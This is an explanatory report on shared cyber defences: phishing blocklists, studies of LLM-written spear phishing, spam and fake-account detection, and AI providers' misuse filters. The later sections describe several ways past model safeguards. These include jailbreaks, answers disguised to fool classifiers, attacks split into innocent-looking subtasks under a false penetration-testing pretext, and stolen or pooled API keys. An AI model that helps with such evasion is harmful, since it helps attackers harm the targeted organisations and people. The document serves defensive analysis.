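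### What makes an address hard or easy to replace

Besides paying a dollar or so for a new domain, an attacker usually gets a certificate for encrypted connections, which some providers issue for free and which makes a site look safer to visitors. In Oest and colleagues' data, 67% of phishing addresses used encryption, and they accounted for 86% of victims. But certificate providers record new certificates in public logs, whereas changing a program's code leaves no public record. Kaur and colleagues used these logs to examine sites soon after they were set up.

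A newly registered domain also lacks a long history. Security products can treat it as suspicious, so an attacker may have to let it age before using it.

An attacker who breaks into an existing website avoids most of these costs. They get a domain with a history, a certificate and a server, all of which somebody else has paid for. Four of the ten largest campaigns that Oest and colleagues followed used hacked sites, and another three used free domains or free space on somebody else's domain. The defender then has to decide whether to block a site that also has legitimate visitors.

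Cloud services cause the same problem on a larger scale. A content delivery network, for example, serves many unrelated websites from the same internet addresses. Li and colleagues found thousands of such addresses in threat feeds, and blocking them would have cut off harmless sites too.

Attackers can also hide among innocent users by renting access to home connections or taking over the routers that provide them. Home IP addresses often change hands, and several people may use one at the same time. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address* (2020) detected such sharing through the file-exchange network BitTorrent. If one infected machine puts a shared address on a blocklist, everyone using that address can lose access to websites.

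Attackers automated the choice of new addresses long before language models. Some malware uses a fixed procedure to calculate new domain names, and its operators register a few of them in advance. The Conficker worm made this method famous in 2008 (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018). But the procedure itself repeats, so defenders who work it out can calculate the same names.

Defenders can also look for what connects the addresses in a campaign. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to find others that share its infrastructure. The system found 77,391 addresses that were missing from the researchers' original data, an average of about 750 per campaign. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of about 90 security products. A single product's verdict is weak confirmation, and some of the remaining addresses may have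 been harmless. A list of exact addresses needs a separate victim report for each one, whereas a rule based on their shared infrastructure needs only one report.

### What AI changes

Metcalf and Spring expected attacks to continue despite fast sharing, but they thought it would force attackers to use new infrastructure for each attack instead of reusing it against several organisations. This would help defenders if new infrastructure were expensive, but it would also leave shared lists with little to match.

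AI can write a different website for each domain, but it does little to lower the price of domains and hosting. It may have a larger effect on hacked sites, because weaknesses now take less effort to find and exploit. An attacker who could easily break into thousands of small websites could use a different one for each target, each with its own good reputation. The reduced effort makes this plausible, but it is not evidence that attackers are already doing it.

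Attackers still face other obstacles. A victim's computer must be able to reach the attacker's server, new certificates appear in public logs, and defenders can treat a recently registered domain as suspicious. If attackers give every target its own domain, they also create more public records for defenders to search.

Checking those records is also becoming cheaper. Kaur and colleagues' system took a median of 44 seconds per site in tests, using two small models on the researchers' own hardware. It can flag a site before anyone has fallen for it, so the address doesn't need to have appeared in an earlier attack. Adding the site to a blocklist then protects later visitors, if the attacker sends more than one person there.

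### Sharing centres and the law

Much sharing takes place in information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where organisations in one sector tell each other about threats they have seen. This helps because members may face the same attackers. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds, nine of whom also used shared sources. One, who led a team at an oil and gas company, said that others in the industry often reported threats before the paid vendors did.

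In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the government. Kristin Grimes, head of the FBI's Cyber Law Unit, explained its terms on the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat*. A company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information first. In return, it keeps its legal privileges and trade secrets, and it does not break antitrust law by co-operating with competitors. The Act also limits public disclosure of the information and some uses of it by regulators. Companies receive further protection from liability if they share through the Department of Homeland Security, whose agency CISA runs the Automated Indicator Sharing exchange.

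At the start of 2026, the Act was due to expire on 30 January unless Congress renewed it. Grimes stressed that sharing would remain legal during a lapse. Under a 2014 Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission policy, proper sharing of security information does not violate antitrust law. Exemptions from public records law would still apply, as would separate rules for banks and communications providers. A company could also ask the FBI for a subpoena and hand over the information under that legal order.

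Companies would therefore mainly lose a single clear set of rules, rather than permission to share. That could still matter a great deal for sharing addresses. Grimes describes lawyers as the gatekeepers of many conversations with the FBI, and if a legal review takes two days, a phishing site that lasts the typical 21 hours will be gone before the warning goes out.

### Sharing techniques and weaknesses instead

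Information about how attackers work stays useful for longer than a list of their addresses, and the 2015 Act covers it too. Many customers already value it. Of the 14 people Bouwman and colleagues interviewed, ten said they received reports, and the same number said they received indicators. The interviewees worried less about how many attacks a feed missed than about how much of their analysts' time it took.

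A firewall can load a list of addresses within minutes, but somebody has to turn the description of a technique into a rule and check that the rule does not raise alarms about ordinary work. One bank employee estimated that a threat intelligence team, including six or seven staff, costs €1 million to €1.5 million a year. A small firm can't afford that, so it benefits from knowledge of techniques only if a supplier builds the rules into a product.

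A small firm can install an update that fixes a software flaw without knowing who exploited the flaw or from which address. The update also works against attackers who use a new server for every victim. Until the supplier releases the update and the firm installs it, blocking known addresses may still stop some attacks. Fake shops and fraudulent job offers don't exploit software flaws, so there is no update to install against them.

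## Filters for phishing, spam and fake accounts

Fraud that needs no software flaw usually reaches its victims as a message, which gives the mail service a chance to stop it. A large mail service can count how many people are getting the same message, which no recipient can do. The count helps because a stranger's email is hard to judge on its own, but one sent to a million people is probably advertising or fraud.

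### Counting near-identical messages

In a collaborative spam filter, mail servers compute a checksum, a short value derived from the message's content, for each message and send it to a shared database. The database returns the number of copies other servers have reported. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, which dates from 2000, works this way. A high count shows only that many people received the message, so each server also needs a list of the newsletters and other bulk mail its users want.

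Spammers can defeat an exact checksum by adding each recipient's name, so some filters compare short runs of words instead. Suppose that Anna receives this message:

> Dear Anna, your account will close on Friday unless you confirm your password on this page.

The message has 16 words and therefore 14 runs of three consecutive words. If Ben receives a copy with only the name changed, two runs differ and 12 stay the same. The two messages contain 16 different runs between them, so they share 12 out of 16, or 75%. A filter that groups messages with more than half their runs in common would count them as copies.

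Now suppose that a language model rewrites the message for Ben:

> Ben, the library needs you to sign in again before your talk on Thursday, or your access will end.

This version has 17 three-word sequences, and none of them appears in Anna's message. The two messages share only the words "you", "your", "on" and "will", which appear in all sorts of mail. Both are meant to steal a password, but the filter counts one copy of each.

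Similarity hashes let servers make this comparison without exchanging the text. One method puts every run of words through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two messages have the same smallest result equals the share of runs they have in common. With 100 hash functions, Anna's message and Ben's copy would share about 75 results, while the rewritten version would share almost none.

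When a user reports a phishing email, the mail service can block further copies and remove those already in other inboxes. In the reuse model, removal shortens the effective delay, because the report can then also protect people who have received the message but not yet acted on it. But the service still has to find the other copies. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) recommends automatic removal, and suggests that staff also search for messages with links or subject lines similar to those of a known bad one.

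### Working out the spammer's template

Spammers responded to shared checksum databases by writing templates, which are form letters with gaps that software fills with random characters or with phrases from a list. The spammer sends the template to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and each computer produces its own versions. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) mentions one campaign that sent almost 350 million messages from nine templates.

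Their system, Judo, works out the template from the messages. The researchers ran captured botnet programs in a closed environment and collected the spam they tried to send. Judo first finds the pieces of text that appear in every message. For each gap between them, it lists the phrases if the same few keep recurring, and otherwise records only what kind of characters appear there. The resulting pattern should match every message the template can produce, including those the spammer hasn't sent yet.

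The researchers tested Judo on templates from the Storm botnet. For messages containing web links, 1,000 samples were enough to catch everything, and 50 were enough for 99% of the templates. With ten samples, Judo missed 14% of messages on average. Short messages promoting cheap shares, which had no links, were harder to catch. Judo missed 0.2% of them with 1,000 samples but 45% with 100, because it could not produce a pattern that was safe to use for nearly half of the templates.

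In a more realistic test, Judo learned from the spam sent by one computer in a botnet and filtered the spam sent by others. With 100 samples per pattern, it missed between 0.1% and 1.1% of the spam from four botnets. The patterns did not match any of the more than a million legitimate messages. Each computer in two of the botnets sent between 118 and 194 messages a minute, so even 1,000 samples took less than nine minutes to collect.

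Pitsillidis and colleagues recognised that spammers could evade Judo by giving each computer a template with its own features. A pattern learned from one computer would then fail on the rest. They also thought spammers could vary their messages only so much, since the text had to make sense to the reader. Language models largely remove this limit, because they can write any number of grammatical messages with no fixed text for Judo to find. The attacker's prompt replaces the template, but knowing the prompt doesn't reveal the exact words of the next message.

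### Experiments with personalised phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could write spear phishing emails, which are phishing emails tailored to individual people. They recruited 101 people, mostly from universities, and divided them into four groups. The participants knew only that they would receive targeted marketing emails. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The process cost about four cents per email, while the same work took a researcher 34 minutes by hand.

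The control email shows how well collective reporting works against copies. The researchers had planned to use real spam from their own inboxes as the control, but many mail programs blocked it, often because people had already reported its text or links. The researchers then reworded it until every mail program they tested accepted it.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment on the 7,741 employees of a German university (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Their tool started with only an email address and searched the web. Small language models on the researchers' own hardware wrote the messages for less than three cents each.

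| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% if written by a person, 3.7% if written by AI |
| Written by an expert for the target or group | 54% | 24.2% |
| Written by AI for each person | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI had matched human experts, but each group had only about 25 people, so the 12% represents three people and the other percentages 13 or 14 each. The comparison also favoured the AI, because the expert wrote one email for the whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. In the larger study, an expert spent seven minutes on each target, and people clicked on the expert's emails more than twice as often as on the AI's. The models in that study had at most 14 billion parameters and were far weaker than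 the best models of 2026, so the gap may since have narrowed or closed.

An earlier experiment with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), found click rates of 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 69–79% for emails designed by experts. Better models could explain the improvement in the next study, although the emails and participants also differed. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) is a journal version of the 101-person experiment, so it isn't a replication.

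Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison overstates its effect. They could personalise emails only for people with information online, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. They also sent generic emails to six groups of about 100 people who did have information online. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%. Among people with information online, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7.

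More information about a target did not make the emails more effective. People with the most information online clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with over 12% for everyone else. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles, which left fewer concrete details in the email.

A click shows that a message persuaded someone to open a link, which is only one stage of an attack. The chance that a message leads to a loss is

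*chance of delivery* × *chance of a click once delivered* × *chance of a loss after a click*

and these experiments measure only the middle term. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their server through. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise, so nobody had the chance to enter a password. Heiding and colleagues had no figure for the last term either, and borrowed one from marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. At that rate, a 10% click rate would produce one loss for every 425 emails delivered.

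The university had also warned its employees to expect a phishing exercise, which probably made them more careful. On the other hand, security software can inflate click counts by opening links automatically. Click counts also miss frauds that ask for a reply instead of a click.

Evidence from real attacks is much less precise. Microsoft has published a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing, 4.5 times the rate for ordinary phishing, but these figures match those in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, so they are probably not independent. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers ask models for the structure of finance and personnel departments at large companies, which helps them write to the right people. Microsoft's *Protecting organizations from AI-assisted executive impersonation and invoice fraud* (2026) describes a campaign that used AI to impersonate executives and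 send fake invoices to finance teams. Both sources show that criminals use AI to tailor messages, but not how often those messages succeed.

### What repeats when the wording changes

On 1 June 2026, an attacker sent emails to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. Some asked for a list of customers with unpaid bills, and others asked the payroll department to send an executive's salary to a new bank account. Software filled in the executive's name and the recipient's address. Each organisation received fewer than two emails on average, so few could have recognised a mass campaign from their own mail. Microsoft could see the campaign because it handles mail for many organisations.

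The emails contained no links or attachments, so a list of malicious links would not have caught them. But they all came from one domain, and the replies went to three other domains. The emails also had a distinctive marker between their parts, which a common programming library adds by default. A language model could have written every email differently without changing any of these features.

The sending domain passed two standard checks. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish which servers may send its mail, and DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. Passing these checks shows that a message came from the domain it names, but that domain may belong to a criminal. The checks still help a shared defence by giving it a sender it can reliably recognise and block.

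As with malware, new domains cost more than new text. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a $1 domain could send about 100 emails before filters began to block it. A separate domain for every recipient would cost 25 times as much as having AI research and write the email. Czybik and colleagues' emails each had their own text, but they shared a small set of invented senders, and the researchers note that a filter could have used the senders' names to catch the campaign.

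Attackers can avoid some of this cost by pretending to be a sender the recipient trusts. Microsoft describes phishing emails that appear to come from the recipient's own organisation, sometimes from the recipient's own address. Authentication checks can catch these emails if organisations enforce them. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), covering July to September, warns about messages impersonating familiar business services at organisations that had overridden their normal security settings.

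Attackers who send very different messages may also rent tools from the same supplier, so disrupting that supplier can stop them all. Tycoon2FA, a service that sold ready-made phishing pages, accounted for an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month in the second half of 2025. Microsoft led an operation against it in March 2026, and by June the number had fallen to 1.2 million. No other service had replaced it on the same scale by then, although phishing overall rose sharply at the end of September. In October, Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) reported action against another group of phishing suppliers and a marketplace that sold their tools.

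The request is another feature that attackers cannot remove entirely, since they must eventually ask for money, a password or something else of value. But they can leave it out of the first message. In the second quarter of 2026, 87–92% of the opening messages in business email fraud were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?" Only 3–8% asked for a specific payment or document. Blocking such ordinary wording would also block legitimate mail, and the attacker can tailor later messages to each victim's replies.

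Attackers can also move the same fraud to a channel with little text to filter. By the end of June, they were making nearly ten times as many calls through Microsoft Teams as in mid-2025. Most calls came between 14:00 and 20:00 UTC on weekdays, and almost none came at weekends. This pattern helps defenders little, because honest callers also work on weekdays.

Security companies' reports show that many attackers still run mass campaigns with one theme. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes one from November that targeted several industries worldwide. But these companies usually identify a campaign by what its messages have in common, so they would miss many emails written for one person and sent from an address used only once.

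### Whether filters can recognise AI writing

If language models write in a recognisable way, a filter might be able to detect their emails even when no text repeats. Heiding and colleagues' results offer some support for this. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to judge how suspicious 381 emails were. It flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails from online collections, so it caught every one that an AI had written.

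However, the model was screening for suspicious emails rather than AI writing, and it often cited the sender's details as its reason. The AI-written emails also came from a single tool with the same instructions, which may have made them alike. The sample of 18 legitimate emails is too small to show that the method rarely flags such email by mistake. A filter that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate email would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

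Other evidence, however, suggests that filters can miss AI-written phishing. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, although it exempted the researchers' server, so this is weak evidence about normal use. *SoK* (2025), a research review, describes how the language of AI-written phishing differs from that of human-written phishing, but also why the features that filters usually check can fail to reveal it. People do not seem to detect it reliably either. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written phishing emails as less suspicious than real ones.

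Even a perfect detector of AI writing could not identify fraud on its own, because many honest people use the same models to write emails. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same message if the request just said "email". They argue that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. AI writing could still be one clue among several, for instance when a new sender claims to be an executive and asks to change a bank account.

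### Fake accounts that work together

Social media platforms face a similar problem when one person or group runs many accounts made to look independent. Each account may seem harmless on its own, so platforms search for accounts that behave too much alike. They can connect accounts that post the same text, share the same links or act at the same times, and then investigate groups with many connections.

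Matching timing can be strong evidence that accounts are coordinated, but only if it repeats. Suppose people who share a link do so at random times over one day, which has 1,440 minutes. Two unrelated accounts that both share it have a 1 in 1,440 chance of doing so in the same minute. If both share three links, the chance that they match on all three is about 1 in 3 billion. But a platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so if every account shared those links, about 170 pairs would match by chance. With four links, the expected number falls to about 0.1. Real users also react to the same news at the same time, so a platform needs more matches than it would if timing were random.

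A language model can give each fake account its own opinions and style, which defeats a search for copied text. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate, join online communities and create a false impression of agreement. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on their work to define such a swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common goal with some independence. An older botnet that posts prepared messages on a schedule would not qualify.

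Schroeder and colleagues' paper warns about what such swarms could do but does not test whether platforms can detect them. There is little public evidence on how well platforms find coordinated accounts when each writes differently. There is also little sign so far of large-scale use of swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes fully autonomous swarms as not yet proven to be widely deployed. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that propagandists were using its models to write articles and develop tools, but had gained no breakthrough capabilities from this. Undetected swarms would not appear in such reports, so this evidence cannot rule them out.

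Attackers would still have to create or acquire the accounts they use. Microsoft found that bots made 90% of the 15.9 billion account-creation attempts it monitored. Accounts created in bulk may share a device, a network address or a range of phone numbers, whatever attackers later write with them. Attackers can avoid these links by stealing or buying established accounts, but those cost money, and the activity on them may change noticeably when a new owner takes over.

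The purpose of the campaign also limits how independent the accounts can appear. To make an opinion look popular, many of them have to support it while people are still discussing the subject. Random delays would stop them from all posting in the same minute, but delays of several weeks would make the posts too late. Platforms can therefore look for accounts that repeatedly support the same causes at around the same time, even if they never post the same sentence. Genuine supporters of a political party or a football club do this too, so the pattern doesn't prove that accounts are fake.

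## Misuse filters run by AI companies

A mail service or social media platform sees only the finished message. If an AI model wrote it, the company that runs the model may also have seen the request, along with requests for messages to other targets. AI companies can therefore run two shared defences that no victim could. They can learn from one attempt to get past a model's safeguards and block similar attempts by other users, and they can connect attacks that the victims would see as unrelated.

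### Learning from a few jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a model gives help it is supposed to refuse. Many providers add a filter, often a second model, that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, noted that people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They proposed that providers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly, instead of relying on a filter nobody could beat.

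In their method, the provider starts with one or a few successful jailbreaks. A language model writes many imitations, which use the same approach to ask for other harmful things. The provider then trains the filter on the imitations and on ordinary requests that it should allow. The researchers tested this on six known kinds of jailbreak and three language models, with 1,000 attempted imitations of each kind.

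In tests, a filter retrained on one example of each kind of jailbreak cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by an average of 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants it had not trained on, such as the same approach with a different disguise, by 93.6%. The filter blocked few additional harmless requests.

The gap between the two results matters to an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a jailbreak originally works half the time. After a 99.6% reduction it works about once in 500 attempts, but after a 93.6% reduction it works about once in 31. An attacker who alters each attempt therefore needs far fewer attempts to succeed, although each failure gives the provider another chance to notice.

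The imitations account for much of the filter's success. Jailbreaks of both types succeeded 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% of the time with all 1,000. In effect, the defender uses AI to produce variants before attackers do, so seeing one attack helps block many later ones. Peng and colleagues also had a model write text patterns, much like YARA rules. These worked well on similar jailbreaks but lost more of their effect on the variants than the filter did.

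Even the variants belonged to one of the six kinds in the training data, so the 93.6% is little evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of jailbreak. The test sets were also fixed, while a real attacker can adjust an attempt until it gets through. The researchers warn that attackers who know how the system adapts may be able to design jailbreaks around it.

An update to a provider's filter applies to every user of the model at once. But the provider must first discover that a jailbreak has worked. Peng and colleagues assume the provider can do this by checking answers after sending them. They expect their approach to work best when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs a long series of answers. If a single answer is enough to cause a disaster, the provider would update its filter too late to prevent it.

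### Filters that judge the answer

Later filters rely less on having seen a particular jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attacker can word a request in many ways, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information, so that feature repeats from one attack to the next.

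However, the attacker can ask the model to disguise its answer. An earlier version of the system checked requests and answers separately, and testers got past it with answers that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Two attacks that used disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between those scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

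Anthropic's researchers responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier system. At the old rate they would have found about four, so this result alone could be luck. Another version costs less to run and sends only suspicious exchanges to its more accurate filter. Testers found five serious weaknesses in that version in 569,000 attempts, compared with about 11 expected at the old rate. This strengthens the case for the new design, although the test questions and the rewards for testers had changed.

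The final version first runs a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which takes almost no computing power. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the original system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Expert testers outside the reward programme had found jailbreaks for the previous version that worked across many questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

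Hacking is harder to filter in this way because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests, such as asking for help scanning a network. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now block clearly prohibited requests, such as help with ransomware, as they arrive. Security professionals who need help with riskier work that has legitimate uses can apply to a verification programme.

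On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. He said the filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### One campaign, about thirty targets

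A provider can examine how requests fit together even when each one looks innocent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

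The group's software split each attack into small tasks, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

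Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because it went on for so long. At its peak it involved thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human operator could have typed. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

The victims would have struggled to make this connection themselves. The group relied mostly on free, widely used security testing tools, so a warning about those tools would also have implicated honest testers. The attacks were linked by the way the group used Claude, which only Anthropic could see. Anthropic still detected the group too late to protect the organisations already breached, and it is unclear how many further intrusions the bans prevented.

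A list of the group's techniques would not have singled it out either. Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts and found that this group used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, but that several accounts they rated low-risk used more. They scored every account from 0 to 100 for how much concern its use of AI deserved, based on its activity in Anthropic's chat service, coding tool and programming interface. The group scored 100. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score, at 0.27.

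Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to how its software linked the steps, with the model reading the results and choosing what to try next. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this arrangement, so a victim who reports an attack in the catalogue's terms leaves it out. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such patterns. The score reflects Anthropic's own judgement of what is dangerous, and the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the results don't show what share of attackers a provider would notice.

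### The same operator behind different attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case which suggests that a provider can recognise an attack even when the malware keeps changing. Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected their malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. Victims could therefore receive files that looked new, but Anthropic could see the agents repeating the same cycle of checking and rebuilding. The company identified more than 20 targeted organisations.

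The other case involved about 70 fake news websites, with matching accounts on X and more than 250 other accounts that commented on their stories. The articles appeared in about 20 languages and supported opposing political sides, so a search for accounts that promote one cause might have missed the connection. Shared hosting helped Anthropic trace the websites to a single Claude account. Anthropic attributed the operation to a French advertising agency and removed the account before the sites gained much of an audience.

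A provider cannot follow an operation once the results leave its service, so it often cannot tell whether an attack worked. It also depends on outside tips. Anthropic discovered one Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group alerted it.

### Stolen, pooled and resold access

All this works only if each account represents one attacker. Attackers can get around that by stealing API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer when a program calls a model. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them.

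Another criminal found one way into an AI company and tried it on about 30 such companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. A provider that saw all the attempts could easily have recognised the pattern. But whenever the criminal obtained a victim's keys, the attack software switched from its own keys to the victim's, so later requests appeared to come from the victim.

Attackers can also spread their requests across many accounts. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described relay services that combine accounts from several AI providers and hide the pattern of any one user's requests. Other tools register accounts automatically and complete the checks meant to prove that a person is signing up. Attackers can then replace a banned account as easily as a blocked domain name.

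The best figures on evading misuse filters come from cases of companies copying a model's abilities, not from hacking. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Xiaomi sent it more than 400,000 requests in 20 days, through over 1,500 accounts, to train its own models on the answers. Each account averaged about 13 requests a day, which would not stand out from ordinary use. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, another Chinese company, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

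When access is resold, one account may carry requests from many unrelated customers, so the provider cannot treat everything the account does as the work of one person. Banning the account could cut off several attackers at once, but it might also cut off people who thought they had bought legitimate access.

Providers have responded by looking for features that accounts in a pool share. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends analysing the network traffic of relay services. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require users to prove their identity and ban those who fail. This should make accounts more expensive to replace, but the criminal who attacked the 30 AI companies had also used automation to complete identity checks on financial exchanges and marketplaces, and had tricked people into completing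 genuine checks on the criminal's behalf.

Even perfect identity checks would not prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Nobody else sees the requests, and the user can remove any filter that came with the model. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm carried such a model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the attacks' falling cost largely to freely available attack software, used with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Either kind of access partly or wholly hides attackers from the model's provider.

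Stricter filters may push some attackers towards these alternatives. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of its Claude Fable model after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

### Privacy, and what providers share

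A filter that checks one exchange at a time needs no record of earlier ones. To find a campaign spread over weeks, a provider has to keep such records and link them across its products. It has to keep honest customers' conversations too, because it can't know in advance which accounts will matter.

A provider can learn sensitive information by examining the requests it receives. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's investigators could tell that one customer was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person, and that another had revealed internal code and working passwords from several large companies. These customers had not chosen to send Anthropic anything. The investigation exposed a serious breach of their privacy, but it also involved examining their data.

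Identity checks also have a drawback, because some people have good reasons to remain anonymous. People whose keys are stolen may be suspected of what the thief did with them. Little public information exists on how many innocent customers' conversations investigators read, which makes these drawbacks hard to weigh against the attacks that monitoring prevents. Automatic screening reduces the number that people need to read, but at a flag rate of just 0.05%, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would still flag 50,000 of them.

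Providers share some of what they find. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic regularly gives technical indicators, techniques and findings to partners in government and industry. In one case, the makers of a network of fraudulent dating apps had used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for other tasks. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies, each of which could have seen only part of the operation. It also published some of the domains and internet addresses involved, which can be added to ordinary blocklists.

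Sharing a jailbreak could be more useful than sharing an address. If *Rapid Response*'s results carry over to current systems, a single example from one provider could help another block a family of similar attempts before anyone tries them on its model. The provider sharing the example would first have to remove the customer's private data, and would have to keep the example away from people who might use it. It is not publicly known how often or how quickly AI companies exchange such examples.

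## Diversity among defenders

An attacker who finds a way past an AI company's misuse filter can use it wherever the company runs that filter. The same is true of any widely used operating system, browser or security product. If systems differed enough, an attack that worked on one victim might fail on the next, even if no shared defence recognised it.

### The monoculture debate

In *CyberInsecurity*, published eight months after the Slammer worm, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft Windows, with about 94% of the US consumer market, had become a danger to society. Nobody can guard every home computer the way specialists can guard a unique system such as an airport's flight control, so home computers are open to cascade failure, in which each infected machine attacks others. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but an attack that works on one machine also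 works on an identical spare. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted users to spread the risk over several kinds of system.

They also accused Microsoft of tying its products together so tightly that customers could not leave, and called on governments to act. The trade association that published their report had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

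The main objection to diversity was cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Geer called platform diversity "the only answer". Aucsmith replied that organisations standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers, and would have to rewrite their own applications for each extra system. Airlines likewise limit the types of aircraft they fly, although a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) added that staff who run two systems have to watch for flaws in both.

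Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm had reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs, and suppliers could quickly send all of them a patch or a signature. One system secured by experts may also be safer than two maintained by less expert staff. The Storm figures show that a shared operating system did not expose everyone equally, but they don't show how much each of these protections contributed.

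Schneier also thought that two systems were little better than one. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from one flaw, but could not think of more than three that an organisation could realistically use. Even these would share standards for web pages, documents and network traffic, and a flaw in a standard can affect every system that follows it.

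### When the defence is the common weakness

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. No attacker was involved. The software was meant to protect these computers, but it failed on many of them at once because they had received the same update. Spare computers running the same software offered no protection.

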